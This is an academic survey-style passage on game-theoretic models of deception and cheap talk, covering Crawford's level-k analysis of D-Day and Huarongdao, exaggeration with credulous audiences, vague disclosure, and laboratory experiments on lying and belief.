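Sophisticated senders make a similar correction. All Liars and Truthtellers attack Calais, so sophisticated senders attack it only about 27 per cent of the time. They also adjust their attacks to the message so that, across all senders, the probability of an attack on Calais is 42 per cent after either message. A Believer who hears "Calais" and defends it loses 1 with probability 0.58. If he hears "Normandy" and defends that, he loses 1.4 with probability 0.42, so his expected loss is also 0.58. Every type in either role gets the standard equilibrium payoff, as Crawford shows for this case in general.

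Sophisticated receivers protect Believers without intending to, by removing the profit from fooling them. This leaves sophisticated senders willing to randomise, which evens out the Believers' losses. The protection requires many sophisticated players among both senders and receivers. If 80 per cent of receivers are sophisticated but the senders are the same as in the first example, the sophisticated sender again feints at Calais and now earns 0.95. Each Believer still loses 1.04 because his loss depends only on what senders do, so sophisticated receivers help him only if senders respond to them.

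Having many sophisticated senders does not prevent lying. If 80 per cent of receivers are Believers, 5 per cent Inverters and 15 per cent sophisticated, a sophisticated sender does best to say Normandy and attack Calais. She earns 1.12 and harms Believers as much as a Liar would. Crawford suggests that sophisticated types would spread through a population until everyone's payoffs were equal, but the model takes the share of each type as given, so it does not describe this change.

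### When every receiver believes

As the share of Believers approaches 1, the sender can earn 1 by saying Calais and attacking Normandy, or *a* by saying Normandy and attacking Calais. She tells the lie that wins the larger prize, so when *a* is 1.4 she earns 1.4 in every encounter. A Truthteller facing the same receivers earns nothing.

The sender no longer needs to be sophisticated, because a level-1 Liar does the same thing. Sophistication helps in this model when a sender has to judge which group is larger, or decide whether there are enough sophisticated receivers to make Normandy worth attacking. If there are no Inverters and *a* is 1.4, a sophisticated sender switches from Normandy to Calais once Believers exceed 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent, of receivers.

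### D-Day

*Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) describes Operation Fortitude, a deception in which the Allies invented an army group under General Patton and gave it plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks near Dover and rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary. The Allies also produced coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept and gave false information to known enemy agents. The German high command took the Normandy landings for a diversion, and nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the invasion began.

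Crawford raises two questions about this outcome. Why did the Germans let an easily faked message from their enemy influence them? And if the Allies expected the trick to work, why didn't they feint at Normandy and land at Calais, where an unopposed landing was worth more?

In Crawford's model, the Allies lie because they think Believers outnumber Inverters. They attack Normandy because sophisticated Germans will be defending Calais against the more common, less sophisticated kind of attacker. Those Germans accept that a sophisticated attacker will sometimes beat them at Normandy, because defending Normandy instead would expose them to heavier losses at Calais.

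Crawford illustrates how many of each type this explanation needs with a case in which *a* is 1.4, Believers are three times as common as Inverters, and Liars are three times as common as Truthtellers. The Allies then feint at Calais and attack Normandy if fewer than 58 per cent of receivers are Believers and fewer than 26 per cent of senders are sophisticated. He considers both ranges plausible. If more than 58 per cent of receivers are Believers, the Allies instead feint at Normandy and attack Calais.

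Crawford has since described this result too broadly. In *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* (Crawford, 2005), he states that the Allies feint at Calais when sophisticated players are rare in both roles, and that they never do the reverse in an equilibrium without randomising. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey he wrote with Miguel Costa-Gomes and Nagore Iriberri, repeats both claims. But Normandy is the better target only if *rs* exceeds (*a* − 1)·*rb*, which fails when sophisticated receivers are very rare and Believers are the larger group. At the 58 per cent limit in Crawford's example, about 23 per cent of receivers are sophisticated. The model therefore explains D-Day only if the Allies thought they had a fair chance of facing a sophisticated opponent.

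The survey also suggests that the Allies may have been level-k players who expected the Germans to believe them. That would explain the false message but not the landing site, because in the model every level-k sender attacks Calais, and only a sophisticated sender would feint there and land in Normandy.

D-Day is weak evidence for the model. Nobody measured the shares of the types, and Crawford admits that the history was much more complex. The standard equilibrium can also produce the same attack and defence by chance. With *a* at 1.4, the Allies attack Normandy while the Germans defend Calais with probability 0.58 × 0.58, or 34 per cent, which makes it the most likely of the four outcomes. But the standard equilibrium cannot explain why the Allies took such trouble over a message that the Germans should have ignored.

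### Huarongdao

The ambush on the Huarong Road in *Three Kingdoms* has the same structure, except that Kongming's fires are a truthful message, which Cao Cao takes to mean the opposite. Because the story is fiction, its author can report what both men were thinking. Kongming follows the rule of "letting weak points look weak and strong points look strong", while Cao Cao relies on military texts that recommend a show of force where one is weak.

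Crawford assigns the game illustrative payoffs. If Cao Cao is caught, Kongming gains 2 and Cao Cao loses 2. Each also gains 1 by taking the easier Main Road, whether or not there is a capture. Kongming would therefore earn 3 by catching Cao Cao on the Main Road, but he earns 2 because he catches him on the Huarong Road.

Crawford places Kongming on one of the levels, which explains why he sends a truthful message if Inverters outnumber Believers, but not why he waits on the Huarong Road. A level-k Kongming who was sure that Cao Cao would invert the message would light his fires on the Main Road and wait there. Cao Cao would conclude that the Huarong Road was dangerous, take the Main Road and be caught, and Kongming would earn the full payoff of 3.

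A sophisticated Kongming might choose the Huarong Road if sophisticated opponents avoided the Main Road. With Crawford's payoffs, naming the Main Road and waiting there earns him 3 against an Inverter and 1 against anyone else, for an expected payoff of 1 + 2*ri*, where *ri* is the share of Inverters. Naming the Huarong Road and waiting there earns him 0 against a Believer and 2 against anyone else, for an expected payoff of 2 − 2*rb*, where *rb* is the share of Believers. The Huarong Road is better only if Believers and Inverters together make up less than half of receivers, so more than half would have to be sophisticated. That is a demanding condition here, because the general in the story fell for a double bluff.

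### Can feints work if everyone is rational?

Hendricks and McAfee explain Operation Fortitude without any naive players. Their sender divides a fixed amount of resources between two places, one of which she prefers. The receiver sees a noisy signal of which place is getting more, then divides his own resources. A feint leaves the sender with fewer resources for the real attack.

Babbling cannot be an equilibrium in their model. If the receiver ignored the signal, the sender would stop wasting resources on feints and concentrate on the place she prefers. The signal would then reveal her plans, so the receiver would do better to use it. In equilibrium, he moves resources towards the place the signal indicates. He is right more often than not, but a feint sometimes misleads him.

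The size of the feint depends on how revealing the signal is. Hendricks and McAfee's dividing line is a signal that points to each place with a probability equal to that place's share of the resources. If the signal is noisier than that, the sender puts most of her resources into the real attack and makes a small, predictable feint. If it is more revealing, a small feint would not fool the receiver, and he would learn to infer the opposite from a large, predictable one. She therefore randomises between putting everything into the real attack and putting more than half into the feint. Making the signal still more revealing then helps her, because it becomes easier to mislead the receiver.

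Crawford, whose paper began from an earlier version of theirs, raises three objections. Faking an army was cheap compared with invading, so he considers Fortitude closer to cheap talk than to a large diversion of forces. Their model treats the two places symmetrically, so it cannot explain why the feint was at Calais and the attack at Normandy. It also requires opponents who have never played the game to find a delicate balance of randomised strategies.

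The historical record only partly supports Crawford on cost. Inflatable tanks were cheap, but Hendricks and McAfee report that the Allies also held extensive real manoeuvres and dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. Crawford's objection about symmetry is harder to answer, since the choice of target is what he wants to explain. The two accounts also differ on when deception should occur. In Hendricks and McAfee's model, this depends on what a feint costs and how clearly the enemy can observe it, while in Crawford's it depends on how many receivers believe or invert what they hear, which cannot be inferred from a single invasion.

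### How sensitive are the results to the assumptions?

The feint at Calais requires almost all boundedly rational senders to attack Calais. If one in ten Liars and one in ten Truthtellers in the worked example attacked Normandy instead, those Liars would say Calais. A sophisticated receiver who heard "Calais" would then expect to lose slightly more by leaving Normandy undefended than by leaving Calais undefended. He would defend Normandy, and the equilibrium would break down. With a smaller share of sophisticated senders, the equilibrium could hold with more exceptions.

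Real people are probably not so uniform. Crawford cites an experiment on a similar game without messages, in which one player could win 2 with one action or 1 with the other. About 72 per cent chose the action with the larger prize, compared with 50 per cent in equilibrium. That supports his view that the larger prize attracts people, but more than a quarter chose the other action. The comparison is imperfect because level-k players are more divided when they cannot send messages. When they can, each expects to fool the other side and so chooses the action with the larger prize.

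Level-0 senders are a further complication because they do not calculate and have no particular reason to choose Calais. In the original model, Crawford assumes that they announce Calais and attack it. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* describes the model with no level-0 players in the population, which avoids the problem.

Crawford objects that cognitive hierarchy players have to know τ. The same objection applies to his own sophisticated players, who must know the shares of all the types.

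To use the pure feint, the sender only needs to know whether Believers outnumber Inverters and whether sophisticated receivers are common enough to make Normandy worthwhile. Crawford argues that people could learn such facts from other conflicts that are only loosely similar. But if the shares of Believers and Inverters in the worked example were reversed and she mistakenly still feinted at Calais, she would earn 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55, less than the 0.58 she could have secured without knowing anything about the receivers.

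The result that protects Believers requires much more precise knowledge, because the right amount of randomising depends on the exact shares. It also requires many sophisticated players, and experiments find very few. In their study of 88 people playing guessing games, Crawford and Costa-Gomes found at most one who fitted the sophisticated type, even after checking what information each person had looked up. The 2013 survey presumes that such players are more common outside the laboratory, but cites no estimate.

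Equilibrium theory can predict that messages about intentions will have no effect even when the players' interests are not fully opposed. Huarongdao is not zero-sum, since both generals prefer the Main Road. But in the standard analysis neither general has private information, so they face the same choice of roads after any message. That game has only one equilibrium, so they must play it the same way whatever Kongming has said.

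The sender has a reason to deceive because she wins when the receiver guesses wrong, which would not be true if both sides wanted to end up in the same place. A sender who reports facts instead of intentions often must also choose how much to exaggerate.

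## How much does a sender exaggerate when only part of the audience is credulous?

In the reporting game, a level-k sender adds *b* for each step of reasoning and stops after a fixed number of steps. Sophisticated players' reasoning has no such limit, so something else has to limit the lie. Two companion papers show that credulous receivers can limit it, because a sender who exaggerates too much pushes them past the action she wants. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) assumes that the state has no upper limit, while *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) assumes that it has one.

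The benchmark is Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, in which every receiver is sophisticated. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) restates its result that the sender can only reveal which of a few intervals contains the state. Suppose that *S* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and *b* is 10. The most informative equilibrium then tells the receiver only whether *S* is above or below 30, and he chooses the midpoint of the interval, 15 or 65. A sender whose state is exactly 30 wants him to choose 40, which is equally far from both, so she is indifferent between them.

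### Deriving the lie

The receiver is now credulous with probability α and sophisticated otherwise, and the sender doesn't know which. A credulous receiver chooses *A* = *M*, while a sophisticated one chooses his best estimate of *S*. The sender's loss is again the squared distance between the action and her ideal, *S* + *b*.

Suppose that she adds the same amount *c* to the truth in every state, and that sophisticated receivers subtract *c*. If she reports *M*, her expected loss is

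α(*M* − *S* − *b*)² + (1 − α)(*M* − *c* − *S* − *b*)².

With squared losses, she does best if the average action equals her ideal:

α*M* + (1 − α)(*M* − *c*) = *S* + *b*, so *M* = *S* + *b* + (1 − α)*c*.

In equilibrium, sophisticated receivers must subtract exactly what she adds. That requires *c* = *b* + (1 − α)*c*, which gives *c* = *b*/α. She therefore reports

*M* = *S* + *b*/α.

Sophisticated receivers work out *S* exactly, while credulous ones choose an action that is too high by *b*/α. If the sender exaggerated slightly more, sophisticated receivers' actions would move closer to her ideal, but credulous receivers' actions, which are already above it, would move further away. These two effects cancel out when she exaggerates by *b*/α.

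If every receiver is credulous, the sender reports *S* + *b* and gets exactly what she wants. If only one in four is credulous, she reports *S* + 4*b*. She exaggerates more to a warier audience because sophisticated receivers discount whatever she adds, so the few credulous receivers must overshoot by more before she stops adding to her report.

Kartik and colleagues point out that for the sender to exaggerate, she only needs to believe that the receiver might be credulous. If she is wrong about this and sophisticated receivers know what she believes, she still adds *b*/α, but nobody is fooled.

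Partial caution does not help much either. Suppose the receivers who cannot work out the equilibrium subtract a fixed amount *d* from every report. The sender then adds *b*/α + *d* to the true value, and their estimates are still too high by *b*/α. A level-1 receiver, who subtracts *b*, is in this position when a sophisticated sender knows he does this.

The formula needs a small correction if the state has a lower limit, as a share price does. In the equilibrium that Kartik and colleagues single out, the sender adds only *b* in the lowest state, and her exaggeration rises towards *b*/α in higher states. If *b* is 1, α is one quarter and the lowest state is 0, she adds 1 when *S* is 0, about 3 when *S* is 1.3, and almost 4 when *S* is large.

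### The same chain without a last step

The equilibrium is the limit of a level-k chain in which some receivers always believe the report. Suppose that 40 per cent of receivers do so, and the others reason one step further each time the sender does. She begins by expecting everyone to believe her and adds *b*. When the other 60 per cent subtract *b*, she adds 1.6*b*, as the level-2 sender did in the cognitive hierarchy calculation. When they subtract 1.6*b*, she adds 1.96*b*. Each increase is 60 per cent of the one before, so her exaggeration approaches 2.5*b*, which is the equilibrium value *b*/α.

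Without credulous receivers, each step of reasoning adds a full *b* to the exaggeration, which grows without limit, so the benchmark has no equilibrium of this kind. With some credulous receivers, the sophisticated sender's exaggeration approaches a finite limit, even though she reasons through infinitely many steps.

Reports alone may not be enough to tell which model is right. If half the receivers are credulous, the sophisticated sender and a level-2 sender both report *S* + 2*b*. The models differ more clearly in how receivers behave. In the equilibrium, every receiver who discounts the report discounts it by the right amount, whereas a level-k receiver does so only if he is at the sender's level. The sophisticated sender also exaggerates more if she learns that fewer receivers are credulous, while a level-k sender doesn't change her report because she still believes that all receivers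 are one level below her.

Like Crawford's sophisticated players, the players in this equilibrium need to know a lot about the population. The sender must know α, and sophisticated receivers must know what she thinks α is.

### When the sender would rather be honest

In this equilibrium, the sender gets the action she wants on average but rarely in any single encounter. A sophisticated receiver chooses *S*, which costs her *b*². A credulous one chooses *S* + *b*/α, which costs her (*b*/α − *b*)². Her expected loss is therefore

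(1 − α)*b*² + α(*b*/α − *b*)² = *b*²(1 − α)/α.

If the sender had to tell the truth and all receivers knew it, everyone would choose *S* and she would lose *b*². Lying is better for her only if (1 − α)/α is below 1, that is, if more than half of receivers are credulous.

| Share credulous (α) | Exaggeration | Sender's expected loss | Loss of a credulous receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | 0 | *b*² |
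| 3/4 | 1.33*b* | 0.33*b*² | 1.78*b*² |
| 1/2 | 2*b* | *b*² | 4*b*² |
| 1/4 | 4*b* | 3*b*² | 16*b*² |
| 1/10 | 10*b* | 9*b*² | 100*b*² |

When α is below one half, the lie hurts both the sender and the credulous receivers, and sophisticated receivers gain nothing from it. But the sender would do even worse if she just started reporting the truth. With α at one quarter, sophisticated receivers would still subtract 4*b* from her report and choose *S* − 4*b*, raising her expected loss from 3*b*² to 19*b*². Like the seller with few credulous buyers, she needs to commit to honesty in a way that receivers can see.

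The game has other equilibria, so this loss is not inevitable. Kartik and colleagues note that some equilibria in which groups of states share a message may be better for the sender, though worse for sophisticated receivers. Ottaviani and Squintani show that every outcome of the benchmark model is still an equilibrium outcome if α is small enough. In the example with two intervals, the sender would say "15" or "65", and both kinds of receiver would choose that number. But she would keep to these two reports only if sophisticated receivers took a report slightly below 65 as a sign to choose a number above 65. Ottaviani and Squintani consider such beliefs somewhat implausible.

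### An audience that matters only on average

An analyst who publishes a share recommendation may care about the market's overall response more than any single investor's. Kartik and colleagues therefore consider a sender who wants the average action of many receivers to equal *S* + *b*. She again reports *S* + *b*/α, and the average action is

α(*S* + *b*/α) + (1 − α)*S* = *S* + *b*.

In this case, the sender gets exactly what she wants, however few receivers are credulous. Suppose a share is worth $20, an analyst wants the market to value it at $30, and a fifth of investors are credulous. She says it is worth $70. Credulous investors believe her, the others correctly infer $20, and the average valuation is $30.

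With a single receiver, the analyst faces a gamble because the action will be either too high or too low. In a large audience, those errors offset each other, so she never wants to be bound to honesty, even though the few investors who believe her lose enormously.

Kartik and colleagues use this result to defend rules that separate a bank's analysts from its investment bankers. In the standard model, a conflict of interest only makes the bank's advice less informative, so the bank would benefit from removing the conflict voluntarily. If some investors are credulous, the bank can gain by misleading them and may keep the conflict. Requiring the separation would then protect credulous investors without affecting sophisticated ones, who can decode the advice. The argument relies on the analyst caring about investors' average response. An adviser with a single client who is probably not credulous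 would want to be able to promise honesty credibly.

### What a top limit changes

The sender can add *b*/α in every state only if reports can be as high as she needs. Ottaviani and Squintani assume that *S* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *U* and that a credulous receiver never chooses anything above *U*. For states below a threshold *a*₀, the sender still says *S* + *b*/α, and sophisticated receivers learn *S*. Above *a*₀, she has no room to exaggerate by that much, so she sends the same message for a group of states. If α is above one quarter, she sends *U* for all states above *a*₀. If α is smaller, she divides these states into two or more groups and sends a different message for each, all close to *U*.

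The threshold is the state at which the sender is indifferent between the two kinds of report. With *U* = 100, *b* = 10 and α = 0.5, she adds 20 up to a state of 76 and says "100" in all higher states. A sophisticated receiver who hears "90" knows that *S* is 70. If he hears "100", he knows only that *S* is between 76 and 100, so he chooses 88. At *S* = 76, the sender's ideal is 86. If she says "96", a naive receiver chooses 96 and a sophisticated one chooses 76, each 10 away from her ideal. If she says "100", they choose 100 and 88, which are 14 and 2 away. Both reports give her an expected loss of 100.

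As the range of states grows, the bunched states make up a smaller share of it, so the earlier formula is a good approximation when the bias is small relative to the range. But the equilibrium again depends on unusual beliefs about reports that nobody sends. In this example, sophisticated receivers must believe that *S* is 100 if they see a report below 20, and that *S* is 0 if they see a report between 96 and 100. Ottaviani and Squintani chose these extreme beliefs to give the equilibrium the best chance of surviving, so their objection to the other equilibria partly applies to this one too.

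### Does it help to educate credulous receivers?

A campaign that teaches people to distrust biased advice lowers α. The sender must then exaggerate more to reveal the state, so it reaches the top limit sooner and reveals fewer states exactly. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that education may reduce the information receivers get. The table continues the example with *U* = 100 and *b* = 10. The first three rows use their formulas, and the last uses the two-interval benchmark. Losses are average squared errors.

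| Share credulous | States fully revealed | Credulous receiver's loss | Sophisticated receiver's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 90 | 93 | – | 93 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 76 | 350 | 12 | 181 |
| 0.3 | 0 to 65 | 866 | 37 | 285 |
| 0 | none | – | 308 | 308 |

Suppose a campaign teaches some credulous receivers to decode reports, reducing the credulous share from 0.5 to 0.3. The receivers it teaches lose 37 instead of 350. Those who stay credulous hear larger lies and lose 866 instead of 350. Receivers who were already sophisticated also lose more, because more states share the top message. Overall, the average loss rises from 181 to 285.

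The first and last rows show that receivers as a group can do better if they are all credulous than if they are all sophisticated. A credulous receiver effectively lets the sender choose the action, and she chooses *S* + 10 unless that is above the top limit. This error of 10 hurts him less than the vague information that a sophisticated audience would get. *Strategic communication of narratives* (2024) finds something similar in a model where the sender offers interpretations of data. A receiver who understands the sender's incentives is harder to mislead, yet the receiver sometimes prefers to be naive.

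Such results depend on the size of the bias. In the example, a receiver who ignored the sender and always chose 50 would lose 833. Receivers in a wholly credulous audience would each lose more than that if the bias were more than about a third of the range.

Ottaviani and Squintani suggest reducing the bias instead, for example by cutting the links between experts and the lobbies that sponsor them. With half of receivers credulous, halving *b* from 10 to 5 would raise the upper limit of full revelation from 76 to 88 and cut a credulous receiver's loss from 350 to about 94. Sophisticated receivers would benefit too. The case against education is weaker than the case for reducing bias, because it holds only if the sender notices the change in her audience and exaggerates more. If she kept adding 20, education would help those who received it and harm nobody else.

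### Some senders are honest

*Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) allows for honest senders as well as credulous receivers. Strategic senders exaggerate, their messages cluster, and strategic receivers become sceptical. Chen also finds that a strategic receiver may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action.

For example, let the state be a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and let *b* be 4. One sender in ten is honest, and 80 per cent of receivers are credulous. Strategic senders always want an action of at least 5, so they say "5" in every state. Only an honest sender ever says "4", so a sophisticated receiver who hears it chooses 4. When he hears "5", the sender is probably strategic, and the receiver's best estimate of the state is only about 3. Strategic senders could get a higher action from him by saying "4", but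 they would lose more because credulous receivers would then choose 4 instead of 5.

Even tiny shares of honest senders and credulous receivers affect which equilibrium of the benchmark model is plausible. As these shares approach zero, the equilibria that Chen studies approach a most informative equilibrium of the benchmark, and strategic senders use only the top messages. The underlying condition, which Chen and colleagues call "no incentive to separate", is that a sender in the lowest state must not prefer to reveal that state if she could do so credibly.

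In the example with states from 0 to 100 and a bias of 10, babbling fails this test. The receiver would choose 50, but a sender whose state is 0 wants 10 and so prefers 0 to 50. The equilibrium with two intervals passes because the receiver's lower action is 15, which that sender prefers to 0. Honest senders make the test relevant because they sometimes send low reports that nobody else uses. Receivers then have good reason to take those reports literally, instead of holding the odd beliefs that sustain uninformative equilibria.

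Chen's result seems to conflict with Ottaviani and Squintani's finding that all benchmark outcomes remain possible when a small share of receivers is credulous. But their model has no honest senders, so nothing determines what an unused message means. Chen's result also covers only equilibria in which higher states never lead to lower messages.

### Messages that are true but vague

A sender who cannot lie can still exploit credulous receivers if she can choose how much to reveal. A college ranked tenth in the country may call itself a "top 10" college, which is true but makes it sound better than it is. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2018) study a sender who wants the receiver's guess of the state to be as high as possible and may name any range that contains the state. The state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

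In equilibrium, the sender names the range from the true state to 1. Sophisticated receivers know that she would have started the range higher if she could have done so truthfully, so they guess the bottom of the range and are always right. Credulous receivers guess the midpoint. If the state is 0.4, she truthfully says "between 0.4 and 1", which deceives credulous receivers into guessing 0.7.

Suppose instead that a rule lets her either state the exact value or say nothing. Let χ be the share of credulous receivers, who guess 0.5 when she is silent. She stays silent in states below some cutoff *w*, so sophisticated receivers guess *w*/2 when they hear nothing. At the cutoff, she must be indifferent between silence and disclosure:

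χ/2 + (1 − χ)*w*/2 = *w*, so *w* = χ/(1 + χ).

If half of receivers are credulous, the sender stays silent in the lowest third of states. Sophisticated receivers lose some information, but the average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.040 for credulous receivers and from 0.042 to 0.022 across all receivers. Deversi and colleagues prove that the rule reduces the average error whatever the share of credulous receivers. Educating receivers has no perverse effect under this rule, because the cutoff falls and the sender discloses more when fewer receivers are credulous.

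Without credulous receivers, the rule would make no difference, because senders would reveal everything. The sender with the best news would disclose it, which would make silence look worse, so the sender with the next best news would disclose too, and so on down to the worst. Earlier research found that receivers trust silence too much for this process to finish, as Montero and Sheth (2019) note in *Naivety about hidden information*.

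Deversi and colleagues also tested their model with 158 people, who played 15 rounds with states from 0 to 5. When vague messages were allowed, the most common message for every state except 1 was the predicted range, from the true number up to 5. In state 1, senders most often said nothing. Receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom and the midpoint of the range, as the model's two types would suggest. On average, they guessed a quarter of the way up the range, whereas the true state was 13 per cent of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classified 57 per cent of receivers as sophisticated.

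Precise language most clearly helped naive receivers, whose guesses were closer to the truth by about 0.25 points on the six-number scale. Across all receivers, the improvement was 0.06 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It rose to 0.16 and became significant when Deversi and colleagues kept only the 828 of 1,185 observations in which senders followed the theory exactly. Much of the difference between these two estimates came from a few senders who had the highest number and inexplicably said nothing, almost all of them under the precise rule.

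## Do people in experiments lie and believe as these models predict?

Senders in Deversi and colleagues' experiment could be vague but could not lie. Most tests of level-k models allow lies, and they use a small version of the reporting game in which the sender sees one of a few whole numbers and then reports a number. Because there are so few numbers, experimenters can compare each message with the report the model predicts from a sender at each level.

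In an early experiment of this kind, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that senders revealed more about the number than the most informative equilibrium allows, and that receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. They call this overcommunication and analysed it using both level-k types and quantal response equilibrium, the rival model based on random errors. But they also report that senders and receivers earned almost exactly what equilibrium predicts, so the extra information had little effect on payoffs.

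### The five-number game

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, simplified the game and tracked senders' eyes. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and names one of the five in her message. The receiver then chooses a number. He earns 110 points if he chooses the true number, 90 if he is off by one, 57 if he is off by two and 17 if he is off by three. The sender's points depend in the same way on how close the receiver's choice is to the true number plus a bias *b*, which is 0, 1 or 2 and known to both players. In the main version, 36 students at Caltech played 45 rounds in fixed roles, changing partners every round.

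In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) repeated the experiment with 118 students in Taiwan. The students played 20 rounds of the same game and then 40 rounds of a simpler one with three numbers.

When *b* is 0, nobody has a reason to lie, and hardly anyone did. When *b* is 1, the receiver learns only whether the number is 1 in the most informative equilibrium. When *b* is 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, and the receiver chooses 3 whatever he hears. The table below gives the level-k predictions, with levels numbered as in the earlier table for the reporting game. The last row gives the messages that would have earned senders the most against the actual receivers. These messages were the same in both countries.

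| Sender | Messages for numbers 1 to 5 if *b* = 1 | Messages for numbers 1 to 5 if *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Level 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Level 2 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Level 3 and equilibrium | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Best against actual receivers | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |

Because messages cannot go above 5, the chain of reasoning reaches the equilibrium after three steps, so researchers cannot distinguish a level-3 sender from one who plays the equilibrium. They can also tell the other levels apart in only a few cases. For example, if *b* is 2 and the number is 3 or more, every sender above level 0 says "5".

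### More information but no more money

The next table compares equilibrium with what happened. The correlation between the true number and the receiver's choice measures how much information got through.

| | Equilibrium | Wang and colleagues | Hsieh and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1: correlation | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| *b* = 1: sender's average points | 73 to 87 | 73.3 | 81.5 |
| *b* = 1: receiver's average points | 91.4 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
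| *b* = 2: correlation | 0 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| *b* = 2: sender's average points | 49.0 | 43.3 | 40.6 |
| *b* = 2: receiver's average points | 80.8 | 80.6 | 78.3 |

(Two of the equilibrium entries are ranges because a receiver who knows only that the number is not 1 does equally well by choosing 3 or 4.)

By this measure, people overcommunicated only when *b* was 2. When *b* was 1, less information got through than equilibrium allows. Mistakes probably explain part of the shortfall, since the correlation at Caltech was only 0.86 even when *b* was 0 and the players' interests coincided.

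Overcommunication did not help receivers either when the bias was large. In Wang and colleagues' figures for *b* = 2, receivers earned 80.6 points, slightly less than the 80.8 they could have expected by choosing 3 every time, and the Taiwanese receivers did worse than that. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that payoffs exceeded the equilibrium prediction when the bias was large. With the smaller bias, messages were clearly worth listening to, because receivers earned 6 to 8 points more than they would have by always choosing 3.

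Equilibrium theory correctly predicts that senders convey less information when their interests diverge more from receivers'. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, report that 25 years of experiments support this prediction but give little or no support to the theory's more specific predictions about messages and actions. They also question whether experiments that allow only a few numerical messages are adequate.

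Level-k predicts the direction of the lies better. Crawford points out that equilibrium cannot explain why senders tend to lie in the direction that would move a credulous receiver's action toward the one they want. When *b* was 1, the most common messages at Caltech were one or two above the truth, as levels 1 and 2 predict, and messages below the truth were rare.

### How many steps do people take?

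Wang and colleagues assigned each sender to the type whose predicted messages best fitted hers, allowing for mistakes. Of the 28 senders they could classify, including those in an earlier version with fixed pairs, 18 per cent were at level 0, 25 per cent each were at levels 1 and 2, 14 per cent were sophisticated and 18 per cent played the equilibrium.

These percentages describe very few people. The main version had 17 senders: one at level 0, four at level 1, three at level 2, four sophisticated, four who played the equilibrium and one who fitted no type. Eye-tracking may also have affected how they played. All four equilibrium players were among the seven senders without complete eye-tracking, while all four level-1 senders were among the ten who were tracked throughout. Wang and colleagues see no striking difference between the groups, since their payoffs were similar. But when *b* was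 2, the correlation between number and message was 0.41 for tracked senders and 0.23 for the others, as one would expect if people lie less when observed.

Hsieh and Wang's larger sample gives firmer estimates of the share of senders at each level. They classified all 59 of their senders, using only levels 0 to 2 because 20 rounds were too few to identify higher levels reliably.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
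|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers | 14% | 39% | 47% |
| Three numbers | 12% | 25% | 63% |

Even here, individual classifications were unreliable. When Hsieh and Wang redrew each sender's rounds at random 1,000 times, only 41 per cent of senders in the five-number game were assigned the same level at least 95 per cent of the time. Between the two games, 35 of the 59 senders stayed at the same level, 18 moved up and 6 moved down.

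Hsieh and Wang suggest that the simpler three-number game led senders to expect more sophisticated opponents, and they take this as evidence for level-k over the cognitive hierarchy model. That inference seems weak. Everyone played the five-number game first, so the senders who moved up a level may have had more practice. In the three-number game, level-2 play also matches both the equilibrium and the best reply to actual receivers, so someone who learned by trial and error which message paid best would look like a level-2 reasoner.

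### Could a cognitive hierarchy explain the same data?

Neither team estimated a cognitive hierarchy model, but one can work out what it predicts. For example, when *b* is 1 and the number is 1 in the five-number game, a level-2 sender wants the receiver to choose 2. If τ, the average number of reasoning steps, is 1.5, she expects 40 per cent of receivers to be credulous and 60 per cent to be at level 1. If level-1 receivers discount as in the level-k model and she says "3", the credulous choose 3 and the others choose 2, so she expects 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 110 = 102 points. She expects only 98 from saying "2", so she says "3", as she would in the level-k model.

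The same holds for every other number and for both biases. On the continuous scale used earlier, she compromised on an inflation of 1.6*b*, but she cannot do that when messages must be whole numbers. These experiments therefore cannot distinguish the two models at level 2, where a large share of senders are.

The level shares do give a rough estimate of τ, however. A Poisson distribution with a τ of 2.1 puts 12 per cent of people at level 0, 26 per cent at level 1 and 62 per cent higher up, almost exactly the shares Hsieh and Wang found in the three-number game. Their five-number game had too many people at level 1 for a close fit, but a τ of about 1.5 comes fairly near. Camerer and colleagues' unpublished estimates of τ for signalling games are below 1, which would put more than a third of people at level 0, but no more than a fifth of senders were at that level in either experiment.

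### What senders looked at

If senders reason in steps from the truth, they should look at the payoffs those steps require. A level-1 sender needs to see her payoffs when the receiver chooses the true number and when he chooses the true number plus *b*. A level-2 sender also needs the payoff one step further. Wang and colleagues displayed the payoffs in a table and recorded senders' gaze every four milliseconds.

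Senders looked about five times as long at the row for the true number as at any other row. The receiver does not know the true number, so a sender who carefully imagined his position would have spread her attention more evenly. Senders also spent about one and a half times as long looking at their own payoffs as at his.

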